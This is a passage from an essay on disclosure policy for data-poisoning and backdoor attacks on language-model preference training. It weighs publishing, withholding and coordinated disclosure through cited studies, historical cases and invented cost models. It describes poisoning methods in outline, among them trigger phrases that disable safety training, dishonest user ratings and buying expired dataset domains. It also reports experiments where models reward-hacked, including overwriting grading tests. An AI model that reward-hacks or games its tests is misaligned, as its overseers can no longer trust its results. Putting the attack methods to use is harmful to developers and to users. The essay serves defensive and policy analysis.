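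The history of the field partly supports this. In 2023 at least three papers described attacks on preference data, each with a different aim. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe one by Shi and colleagues, who used a trigger word to make a model misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. *RLHFPoison* reversed selected preferences so that the model would write longer answers. Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* planted a phrase that makes a model ignore its safety training. The last two papers both appeared in November 2023, which suggests that neither team needed the other's paper to get started.

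Other groups have since published on these attacks. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (March 2025) formulates the attack as the mathematical problem of finding the smallest set of added comparisons that produces a chosen behaviour. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (March 2025) has a separate section on attacks against preference training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* appeared in May 2026. Even if secrecy could have helped in early 2023, nobody can now keep the general idea from attackers.

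But these papers are weaker evidence of independent discovery than their number suggests. Four researchers worked on both *RLHFPoison* and the study by Wu and colleagues. Rando, who wrote one of the November 2023 papers, was also a core contributor to the 250-document study. The teams read and cite one another, so the earlier papers may have led to some of the later attacks. Showing that secrecy fails would require an attack that someone kept secret and others found anyway, which a list of published papers can't provide.

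The argument from rediscovery also depends on what others would rediscover. A malicious user could plausibly think of rating false answers highly, but would be much less likely to work out which comparisons most influence a particular model, as Wu and colleagues and others have tried to do. The argument therefore supports publishing the fact that an attack exists, how much access it needs and how well it worked. It gives weaker support for publishing optimised code, which takes more effort to reproduce.

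### Outside scrutiny

Companies say little about how they use ratings, and outsiders have few ways to check whether the process is safe. Published attacks give customers, journalists and regulators specific questions to ask, such as how many accounts would have to cooperate to change an answer. A company that receives the same warning in private can decide the risk is small and say nothing. This is a strong argument for publishing eventually, though not necessarily immediately.

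Publishing the details lets others correct researchers as well as companies. Souly and colleagues could challenge the belief in percentages partly because an earlier team had explained that it trained models of every size on the same amount of text, while real developers give larger models more. The abstract by Wu and colleagues gives their most extreme result, 100% success with 0.3% of the data poisoned, but only the full paper explains that a repetitive dataset helped the attacker. Someone who saw only the headline results would often overestimate the danger. If researchers publish alarming percentages and withhold everything else, developers may spend money on the wrong problem, and nobody outside the team will be able to point out the mistake.

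Defensive research also draws on published attacks. *SAFER* (2025) presents a way to find problematic records in preference data by examining the features inside a reward model that respond to them. Its survey of earlier work cites the attack by Wu and colleagues, among others, as evidence that reward models are vulnerable, and lists three recent methods for cleaning up preference data. Those methods address poor data quality in general, so one can't credit all of them to the attack papers. But *SAFER* also uses small, controlled amounts of poisoning, which is easier when others have described how such attacks behave.

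### What the authors of preference attacks disclosed

The researchers who attack preference data have given much briefer reasons for publishing than Souly and colleagues did. Hilel and colleagues are the clearest about contacting companies. In the July 2025 version of their paper, they write that they "have contacted major LLM providers to support mitigation efforts". They don't name the providers, report any reply, or say when they made contact, so a reader can't tell how long the companies had to respond.

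Hilel and colleagues say they want to inform other researchers and the providers, and don't want to encourage misuse. In the same version, they promise to release their code once the paper is accepted. The paper already contains much of what a reader would need to repeat the experiments, including the training settings and the attack itself. A malicious user can carry out the attack with only a chatbot, without training anything, so the code would mostly help people who want to check the results.

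Baumgärtner and colleagues warn in their ethics section that malicious people who can poison the training data could exploit the weakness, and that the resulting models could manipulate users. They urge developers to adopt countermeasures, in particular to train the reward model and the language model on data from different sources. Elsewhere in the paper they hope it will raise awareness and lead to better defences. The ethics section mentions neither a private warning to developers nor a release of code. Three of the four authors worked at Google DeepMind and the fourth did the research as an intern at Google, so one large developer had people who knew about the attack. That doesn't help its competitors, or the smaller teams that train on the public datasets Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned.

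Wu and colleagues include no ethics statement between their conclusion and acknowledgements. They discuss how feasible the attack is and recommend spreading the work over many annotators and deciding each comparison by majority vote. They also argue that testing many kinds of attack gives a more accurate picture of a system's weaknesses than testing one. That is a reason to study attacks thoroughly, but it leaves open whether everyone should receive the results at the same time.

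*RLHFPoison* describes itself as a preliminary investigation and calls defending against such attacks a challenging research problem. It considers only a basic defence, which filters out records that are hard for the model to fit. These limits can support either side of the argument over full publication. They give other researchers a reason to work on defences, but on the day of publication a reader could learn how to attack and had no proven way to defend.

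Only Souly and colleagues directly weigh the help that publication gives attackers against the help it gives defenders. Baumgärtner and colleagues discuss the harm the attack could do, but not how much their paper could add to it. Hilel and colleagues had the most reason to make the comparison, since any user can try their attack, but their two-sentence impact statement does not directly make it.

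## The case for withholding details

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to compare how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. It followed a dispute over whether OpenAI should release the text generator GPT-2. Both sides had borrowed their ideas from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI was similar enough for those ideas to apply. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

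Comparing how much a paper helps attackers and defenders accounts only for deliberate misuse. A paper that helps attackers more can still be worth publishing, because open research also speeds up science and lets the public see what laboratories are doing.

### What attackers and defenders gain

A paper doesn't help attackers who would have worked out its findings themselves or learned them from other attackers. The rest benefit only if they can use the findings, which depends on whether they read and understand research and on how much they need beyond the paper. Hilel and colleagues' attack requires only a chatbot account, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues' backdoor attack requires access to the developer's data.

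Publishing a defence can also help attackers. Grover, a model from the University of Washington, could both write fake news and detect it. When its developers used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the developers retrained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to make such a detector freely available.

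Under the framework, the benefit to defenders also depends first on what they would have discovered without the paper. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers and may be the most likely to find a weakness themselves, in which case they learn little from the paper. If defenders do learn something new, the benefit depends on how many more people start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to implement.

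Disclosing a software flaw helps defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Research on enriching uranium is at the other extreme, since the design of a centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one. Many kinds of AI misuse are also hard to fix because they exploit social habits that a patch can't change, such as trusting a familiar voice. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone.

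Poisoned preferences are somewhere in between. A developer can change how it uses ratings without asking its users to do anything, so a fix is easy to spread. But the weakness comes from learning from people's opinions, which developers want to keep doing.

### Who gains most from a paper

A published method most helps people who can use it but could not have invented it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". World-class experts are above it because they could find the method themselves, and people who can't follow the paper are below it.

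Publishing an attack helps people who could use it but couldn't have discovered it themselves. This group includes unskilled attackers when the method takes little skill to use. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for people who break into computers with programs they didn't write and may not understand. If only a handful of scientists could have discovered the method, even very able attackers need the paper.

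Simple attacks are often also easy to invent, which reduces the number of cases where withholding details helps. Internet trolls didn't need a research paper to corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that replied on Twitter and learned from what people wrote to it. They sent it offensive phrases until it posted some of its own. A user could also easily think of the attack through user ratings, but couldn't easily find out whether it works.

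### A worked sum

Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula, but their factors fit into a short one. Let N₀ be the number of people who would carry out the attack if nobody published it, and N₁ the number who would do so after publication. Let s be the share of attacks that developers stop because they read the paper, and h the harm from each successful attack. Without publication the total harm is hN₀, and with publication it is hN₁(1 − s). The security value of disclosure is the difference:

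value = h × [sN₁ − (N₁ − N₀)].

sN₁ is the number of attacks that publication prevents, and N₁ − N₀ is the number it adds. The numbers in the table are invented, with h set to 1.

| Invented case | N₀ | N₁ | s | Prevented | Added | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 200 | 60% | 120 | 100 | +20 |
| Method easier to use | 100 | 600 | 60% | 360 | 500 | −140 |
| Method easier to use and to invent | 400 | 600 | 60% | 360 | 200 | +160 |
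| Weaker defence | 100 | 200 | 20% | 40 | 100 | −60 |

Publication does more good than harm when s, the share of attacks the defence stops, is greater than 1 − N₀/N₁, where N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of attackers before and after publication. If a paper doubles the number of attackers, the defence has to stop more than half of all attacks. If a paper multiplies the number by six, the defence has to stop more than 83%. Publishing an easy method is therefore dangerous mainly when few people would have thought of it themselves.

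The harm per attack, h, makes the result larger or smaller but can't change its sign. This holds only if all attackers do equal harm, but people who needed a paper to get started may do less than experts. The formula also assumes that the defence is ready on the day of publication. If it takes a year, the new attackers can operate for that year without facing it.

The value of publishing also depends on what the developer would have done without the paper. If the developer in the starting case would have built the same defence anyway, 40 attacks succeed without publication and 80 with it, so the value falls from +20 to −40.

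Researchers who publish comparisons of defensive and offensive value usually make them in words rather than numbers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that a training method meant to make models more consistent can strengthen existing bad behaviour. The paper states that the defensive value "substantially outweighs the marginal offensive advantage", partly because an attacker must first train the bad behaviour into the model. It adds that leading developers have probably already seen these effects in their own tests. If so, those developers learn little from the paper, and most of its defensive value has to come from helping everyone else.

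### Master keys

In many offices and apartment buildings, each key opens one door and a master key opens them all. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, found that anyone with one ordinary key and access to its lock could make the master key. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) warned that the attack took little skill, left no evidence and required only a metal file and a few blank keys. Blaze knew of no simple or complete remedy except replacing the system with one that had no master key.

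Shevlane and Dafoe contrast the case with software. The method was easy to use, so N₁ is large, and people would have had to change locks all over the world by hand, so s is small. Locksmiths accused Blaze of acting irresponsibly.

But N₀ may have been large too. In *Locks and Full Disclosure* (2003), the security writer Bruce Schneier replied that locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century. He cited a thief who made his own master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes in 1994 and stole jewels worth A$1.5 million. Schwartz (2003) also reported in the *New York Times* that some locksmiths knew the method. Blaze first shared the details only with the lock industry, the police and security specialists. He published a few months later, after seeing evidence that the details were circulating among criminals.

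Publication also gave building owners useful options, even though there was no complete fix. Blaze advised those who had to keep master keys to divide a building into several smaller systems, so that one copied key would open fewer doors. Schneier thought secrecy had kept the weak locks on sale. He pointed out that manufacturers already made locks that resisted the attack, but few customers bought them because they didn't know about the risk.

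Many people in physical security disagreed. Sassaman (2003), writing on a mailing list during the dispute, said their prevailing opinion was that users are not the best judges of the threats they face.

The dispute is hard to settle because nobody counted the people who learned the method from Blaze or the newspapers. Professional burglars may have gained little, but a curious tenant with a metal file could use the method and was unlikely to know it already. The case for withholding is weaker for attacks on user ratings in one respect, since a chatbot company can change its training far more easily than landlords around the world can change their locks.

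### GPT-2 and Grover

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

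OpenAI used the delay to study the risks. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), it gave four research organisations access to the model to study topics such as how to detect its text and how extremists might use it. It also monitored online forums, where it found some discussion of misuse but hardly any evidence of actual misuse. This doesn't show whether the delay worked, because there may have been little danger anyway.

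Two master's students at Brown University replied by rebuilding the largest model before OpenAI released it. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote that the students had no previous experience with language models and estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. They argued that many others could do the same, so withholding the model gave little protection, and that defenders needed such models to recognise machine-written text.

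The replication is good evidence that withholding couldn't stop a capable group with money, but weaker evidence that withholding was useless. Few internet trolls have $50,000 of computing or the training to use it, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging all attackers by the most capable ones. The students also started from Grover's published code and reused many of its settings, so they succeeded partly because another team had published its work.

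Grover's makers themselves withheld its largest version from the public at first. They published the code and the smaller versions, and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. Rowan Zellers, one of the makers, defended the release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019). He thought the model was too weak to do much damage, and pointed out that it cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist could build a bigger one. But he was unhappy with the application process, because checking applicants took a lot of time and his team had made up the rules alone.

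Withholding a model also gives less protection as computing gets cheaper. In May 2024, Willison (2024) described a program that could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20. OpenAI had never withheld that version, but the same trend makes larger ones cheaper to rebuild. The following month, Willison quoted Jack Clark, who had helped write OpenAI's report, warning against using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

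OpenAI could release GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, but a researcher can't release an idea in stages if it fits in a sentence. In preference poisoning, the closest equivalent to GPT-2's largest version is code that finds the most damaging comparisons to change. The general idea is more like Blaze's discovery, because it can be stated in a sentence.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. They would leave out of the decision two arguments that researchers often use to defend risky papers: that another team would soon publish the same thing, and that the paper adds little to what is already in print.

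The rule deals with a real problem, because if ten teams each expect the other nine to publish, all ten will publish, even if each would have preferred that nobody did. Such expectations can also be wrong. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, rebuilt GPT-2 independently and planned to release his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI mostly couldn't find out how far other groups had got with their replications, and they recommended better communication between laboratories.

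The rule makes less sense for papers that are already published. An attacker can read the 2023 papers on poisoned preferences whatever a researcher decides today, so leaving them out of the sum makes N₀ too low and the new paper look more dangerous than it is. Souly and colleagues made this kind of argument when they said their attack was already in the literature, which is reasonable for a method that attackers can look up.

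Many small contributions can together make a difficult attack easy, even if each paper changes very little. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want researchers to judge a whole line of work and the methods likely to grow out of it. Researchers could do that and still take existing papers into account, as long as they don't treat unwritten papers as inevitable.

Researchers deciding whether to withhold details of an attack should also treat attackers and developers alike. If they ignore the chance that attackers will learn of the method from another team's paper, they must also ignore the chance that developers will. Otherwise the comparison will be biased towards withholding.

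### Publications as training data

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. The usual worry is that a malicious person will read it, but developers also train language models on public text, including research papers. Some researchers fear that descriptions of badly behaved AI make later models behave worse. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, a March 2025 essay by Alexander Turner, argues that a model trained to predict text about AIs with bad goals may adopt those goals. Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has also called the idea "pretty hypothetical", according to *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article in Transformer.

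A team at Anthropic had tested a version of it in January 2025. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by defeating the purpose of a task. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without giving examples of it. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said that Claude never did it. They then trained several models further on one set or the other.

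In the largest model, the documents about a badly behaved Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the other documents lowered it to 3.5%. In Haiku, a separate model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. However, the second-largest model showed no increase, and the smallest showed no decrease. Worse behaviour stayed very rare. After some light further training, Haiku tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a version that had not seen the documents.

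Hu and colleagues then gave Haiku training closer to what a real product gets. Test overwriting fell to zero or nearly zero, and most of the increase in deception disappeared, although some milder effects remained. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and list the amount of text as a key limitation. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, which is roughly 44 million words, or about several thousand research papers.

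The experiment prompted a proposal to keep some threat models (accounts of how an AI might cause harm) off the public internet and send them only to people who can act on them. The proposal covers threats that nobody has discussed in public, that take specialist knowledge to think of, or that would be especially terrible. Other threats would stay public, because researchers outside the big companies need to know what to work on and open discussion helps correct mistakes.

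Later work tested the effect from the start of a model's training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, varying only the amount and kind of text about AI in the training data. They asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imagined situations, divided into two sets. The documents they added made up about 1% of the training text and described situations like those in the first set, but they wrote none for the second.

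| Training text | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than adding bad ones or filtering. After Tice and colleagues trained all four models to act as assistants, the one pretrained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the one pretrained on ordinary text. But in other runs, where the researchers added the bad documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted.

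The models were small and answered two-option questions, and the researchers could do only one run of each. They also don't know how many documents it takes to change a model's behaviour, or whether a fixed number would be enough, as in the 250-document study. The results support some concern about what developers put into training data, but they don't show that one more published threat model makes a noticeable difference.

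The argument is even weaker for attacks on preference data. Those papers mostly describe dishonest people rather than dishonest AIs, so a model trained on the papers is unlikely to learn from them that AIs misbehave. But the model might explain the attack to a user who would never have found or understood the paper, which would extend the Goldilocks zone to less skilled people.

### Filtering instead of secrecy

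Developers can leave risky documents out of training data without stopping people from reading them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests filtering out "AI doom" text as a simple remedy. *The case for removing alignment and ML research* goes further and proposes dropping whole forums and collections of machine learning papers. Any company could do this alone, though the essay presents a joint agreement as the better option. Authors can also add a canary string, a unique code that marks a document for exclusion from training.

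Filtering also has drawbacks. The Google DeepMind paper warns that it may make models less capable in general and less useful for safety research in particular, and suggests training a separate, more closely guarded model for that research. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. Canary strings take less effort, but they work only if developers look for them, and a summary on another site may not include the string.

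The same tools can suppress things that people should know. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, notes that someone who filters a public dataset also influences every model that others train on it, perhaps without those developers knowing. Only well-resourced organisations can filter the data and retrain a large model from scratch, so few censors could do this, but each could still affect many models.

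Developers may not have to remove much data. Tice and colleagues got better results by adding good examples than by filtering, although the additions lowered the models' scores on general tests by 2–4 percentage points. Anthropic researchers reported something similar in 2025, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). Their models had gone from reward hacking to wider misbehaviour, and training on documents that broke the association between the two stopped this from happening.

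All of these measures do less harm than secrecy, because they leave the research available to the people who might fix the problem. Secrecy makes more sense for information that a model could use directly, such as exactly how developers monitor its reasoning, if the researcher doubts that every developer will filter it out of the training data.

### What a researcher can withhold

A team can withhold its code and still describe the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe list several things that researchers can publish or withhold separately, including basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models and easy-to-use tools. Each helps different people. An original insight helps skilled attackers who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled attackers, since an expert could rewrite it from the paper.

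| What the researcher withholds | Attackers it hinders most | What defenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| The finding itself | Anyone who wouldn't have thought of it | The warning |
| Exact parameters, such as how many examples to poison | People who can't run their own experiments | A way to judge how serious the attack is |
| Poisoned data | People who would copy it instead of making their own | Material for testing filters |
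| Code or a ready-made tool | People with little technical skill | A quick way to check the results |

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that withholding the code in the starting case cuts new attackers from 100 to 40 and the share of attacks that developers stop from 60% to 50%. Publishing without the code then prevents 70 attacks and adds 40, so the value of publication rises from +20 to +30.

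If the method is easy to use, perhaps 450 of the 500 new attackers don't need the code. Publishing without the code then prevents 275 attacks and adds 450, for a value of −175. This is worse than the −140 from publishing everything, because the defenders needed the code more than the attackers did.

Real attacks on preference data also differ in how much effort working code would save an attacker. It would save a lot with Pathmanathan and colleagues' backdoor, less with Wu and colleagues' simple heuristics, and almost none with Hilel and colleagues' attack through user ratings.

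Researchers can also share the sensitive parts with a few people they trust, as OpenAI and Grover's makers did. Solaiman and colleagues warn that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that when Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the model's weights leaked after 12 days. Shevlane and Dafoe add that even a paper without code often leads to further work that makes the method easier to use.

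Withholding the code protects hardly anyone from an attack that any user could try. Only withholding the finding would keep unskilled attackers from learning of the attack, but developers would also miss the warning unless the researcher told them privately.

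## The case for telling developers first

Supporters of coordinated disclosure want developers to hear about an attack privately, so that they can start working on a defence before attackers read about it. In software security, the process usually deals with a flaw in one company's product, which that company can fix. But weaknesses in how models learn from preferences often have no complete fix and no single company responsible for them.

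### From private report to publication

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University helps researchers and software makers exchange reports of weaknesses. Some of its staff co-wrote *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), which examines how the usual process would cope with machine learning. For an ordinary software fault, that process runs roughly as follows.

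1. A researcher finds the weakness and confirms that it is real.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the company that makes the software. A coordinator such as CERT can help when the weakness affects several companies.
3. The company triages the report, which means checking it, judging how serious it is and deciding how soon to act.
4. Both sides keep the weakness secret during the embargo.
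5. The company prepares a fix, which removes the weakness, or a mitigation, which only reduces the harm it can do.
6. The researcher and the company publish the weakness, so that customers know they have to act.
7. An organisation with the authority to do so gives the weakness a CVE identifier (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a unique number for tracking it. This can happen before publication.

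Whether a weakness has a CVE identifier affects who repairs it. Spring and colleagues explain that when US rules require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the national database, where every entry must have a CVE identifier. Many companies also use scanners that detect which version of a program a computer runs and look up the matching identifiers, but these scanners cannot detect that an annotator voted dishonestly.

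The researcher has to wait, and another team may publish first. The company can no longer decide whether the public learns of the weakness. In return, the company gets time to fix its product, and the researcher gets some protection, because a private report is evidence of good faith if the company later considers legal action.

An embargo needs an end date because the researcher has little other leverage. Cattell and colleagues write that if a software company denies a weakness exists, the person who reported it can only publish and argue the case in public. They describe 90 days as the standard wait. In their 2023 example, researchers at Google found a way to make ChatGPT reveal text from its training data, told OpenAI, and published once the 90 days were up.

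There is some evidence that this pressure works. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study as showing that disclosure greatly sped up the release of software patches. A company that has to retrain a model may not be able to release a fix as quickly.

The benefit of an embargo depends on who hears about the attack and what they do. This example reuses the invented numbers from the previous section's starting case, treating them as 100 attacks per year on each company without publication and 200 with it. Suppose a company needs three months to build a defence that stops 60% of attacks. The table shows the number of successful attacks on one company over six months.

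| When the company starts work | Publish at once | Publish after three months |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the researcher tells anyone | 70 | 45 |
| Only when the attack becomes public | 70 | 75 |

If the researcher publishes at once, 50 attacks on each company succeed in the first three months and 20 in the next three. An embargo cuts the 50 to 25 for a company that uses the time. For a company that never got the report, or ignored it, the embargo only delays the warning, which leads to 5 more attacks. If seven companies have the same weakness and the researcher tells only one, the embargo prevents 25 attacks on that company but adds 30 across the other six, so it does slightly more harm than good.

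The same numbers explain why researchers set deadlines. Waiting indefinitely for a company that does nothing would add 20 successful attacks a year.

### Ten datasets and Wikipedia

Researchers have already used coordinated disclosure for weaknesses in training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image datasets, most of them with captions. These datasets list web addresses instead of including the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users download the images from those addresses, sometimes years later, when some of the domains have expired. Anyone who takes over an expired domain can choose what later users download from it.

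An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60 a year. To test the effect of a small amount of poisoned data, the researchers replaced 1,000 of the roughly 400 million pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M. This was enough to make a model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Without attacking anyone, they also measured how many people an attacker could have reached. They bought a few lapsed domains for each dataset, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

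Wikipedia had a different weakness. Developers train on regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and a snapshot can preserve a false edit that volunteers remove soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, assuming Wikipedia didn't block the attacker first. They based the estimate on past edits and didn't edit any articles themselves.

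The researchers told the maintainers of all ten picture datasets. They also told researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, who acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. They don't say how long anyone had to respond. For the pictures, they recommended publishing each file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, so that a program can discard any picture whose code doesn't match.

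| Dataset or tool | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Four LAION datasets, CC3M and CC12M | Maintainers published hashes | Harmless changes to a picture also fail the check |
| FaceScrub and PubFig | Already had hashes | Most download programs don't check them |
| COYO-700M and VGG Face | No cryptographic hashes reported | Still exposed |
| img2dataset, the most popular download program | The researchers added an option to check hashes | Works only for datasets with hashes |
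| Wikipedia snapshots | Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness | No change reported |

Six out of ten datasets is a good result, but they came from only two organisations. Four belong to LAION, a non-profit, and two to Google, where five of the nine researchers worked. The change to img2dataset may have helped more people, because that program made about three-quarters of the download requests the researchers recorded.

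Checking the hashes can exclude many harmless pictures. CC3M began with 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original files. Checking every hash would mean throwing away 62% of the available pictures, nearly all of them probably harmless, since websites often resize or compress their pictures. A more tolerant kind of hash would keep those pictures, but an attacker can fool it.

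For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that trusted editors could correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Neither change would stop someone who made subtle edits to articles that few people read. The researchers had no general solution for Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, because there is no trustworthy original to compare it with and nobody reviews the changes.

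Three large datasets came out after the paper did, and none of them has hashes. The researchers couldn't have privately warned the makers of datasets that didn't exist yet. The makers could have read the paper, so publishing it didn't solve the problem either.

Hashes would protect preference data even less. They can confirm that a file of comparisons is the one its maintainer released, but the hash will still match if an annotator cast dishonest votes before the release.

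### Weaknesses without an owner

Carlini and colleagues could write to each dataset's maintainer, but when the weakness is in a training method, there may be nobody to write to. Spring and colleagues examined a CERT warning that attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent mislabel things. Gradient descent is the standard procedure for training neural networks, and it works by adjusting their weights in small steps. Nobody maintains it, and there is no list of the products that use it, so a coordinator can't easily tell whom to notify.

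Triage was difficult too. The weakness scored 10, the maximum, on the scale that security teams use to rate severity. It scored so high because scorers are meant to assume a reasonable worst case, and gradient descent can be part of almost any system, including a self-driving car. Spring and colleagues doubted that the score was reasonable.

Software security has a way to handle flaws in shared designs. If nobody can use a communications protocol securely, the protocol gets one CVE identifier, which makes clear that the standards body has to fix it. Under a literal reading of the rules, gradient descent would also get an identifier, but several people at CERT thought such a weakness was better described as a category than as a single fault.

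Practice has also been uneven. By 2024, Cattell and colleagues could cite two CVE identifiers for machine learning systems, one of them for an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. When researchers found a weakness in Cylance's malware detector, CERT issued a warning, but the weakness got no CVE identifier.

Nobody owns the Bradley–Terry model or DPO either. But each company decides whether to train on its users' ratings and how much weight to give them, so it is responsible for its own exposure to the attack that Hilel and colleagues describe. A researcher can write to the companies that collect ratings, as Hilel and colleagues did. Disclosure is harder for poisoned public datasets, because anyone may have trained on a copy and nobody keeps a record of who did.

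A company that receives such a report must decide whether it describes a real weakness. With ordinary software, a researcher can often prove that a weakness is real by exploiting it once. A machine learning model makes mistakes even without an attacker, so one bad answer proves little. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Telling its developer about one missed message is hardly useful, but a repeatable way past the filter is worth reporting.

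Reports about poisoned preferences usually fall between those two cases. Hilel and colleagues' attack is repeatable and had a large effect on which statements a small model chose. But another company can't infer from that how much its own model would change. If a researcher finds a bad answer in a commercial chatbot, the company may update the model before anyone can reproduce it, and users often can't see which version they are using. Repairing the model may also mean retraining it.

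Machine learning researchers also tend to publish results without first warning the people who develop or use the algorithm, which Spring and colleagues call a "zero notification paradigm". They thought a conflict with the customs of software security was "almost certain". They imagined someone posting a new weakness and a widely used product getting a CVE identifier overnight, before its maker had heard about the problem. They didn't predict which customs would prevail.

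Since then, some machine learning researchers have adopted the security custom. The teams behind the dataset study and the ChatGPT study both warned those affected. But the teams shared members, including Nicholas Carlini, so the two studies are weak evidence of a wider change.

### Reporting systems for AI

Cattell and colleagues propose a version of the process for AI called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside what the developer designed the model to do. The developer therefore has to state the design in advance, in an extended model card that describes the system's purpose and its remaining known problems.

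Someone who finds a flaw submits example inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The developer checks that the examples support the claim, then compares them with the model card. If the developer rejects the report, the sender can appeal to an independent panel. If the developer accepts it, a program keeps the examples and periodically tests whether the flaw has come back in a later version.

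The panel would be useful in cases of poisoned preference data, because a company could show it confidential details, such as how the company filters and weights ratings, without revealing them to the researcher.

Other parts of the proposal suit these attacks less well. A report has to contain bad outputs, but a weakness in training may produce none until someone exploits it. The only poisoned outputs Hilel and colleagues had came from small models they had trained themselves. The developer can also exclude known problems it doesn't intend to fix or can't fix within a year by publicly listing them. A company could list dishonest ratings and reject every report about them, although customers could at least read that the problem existed.

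Researchers who want to warn several companies also have to find out where to write. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. They use "flaw" broadly, for conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. This definition covers a weakness in training even if the model hasn't yet done anything wrong.

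Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Only two include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although the people who handle reports said they need this information to decide which to deal with first.

The number of developers that coordinate probably makes the situation look better than it is. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Researchers had asked the group several times where to report a flaw that affected more than one developer, and the answer was often to fill in several different forms.

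Their own system, FLARE-AI, replaces these with one form. The reporter must answer six questions, can answer up to about 30, and then chooses which developers, security agencies and databases should receive the report. The designers consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it.

An embargo is more worthwhile when more companies are told. In the invented example, telling all seven companies would prevent 175 attacks if all seven used the time. But every additional recipient could leak the report. A central store of unpublished flaws would also attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't keep the reports it sends.

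Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI produces more reports or faster repairs. They also leave for future work the flaws that spread between models through shared training data. A poisoned public dataset would cause this kind of flaw, and FLARE-AI can suggest who should receive a report only if someone knows which models are affected.

### Delay, silence and legal threats

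During an embargo, people keep using a product without knowing about its weakness. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how many attackers already know the method. Suppose that 180 attacks a year would happen without publication, rather than the 100 assumed earlier, and that publication would still raise the number to 200. A three-month embargo then prevents only 5 attacks on each company that acts and adds 25 on each company that doesn't, the reverse of the earlier results.

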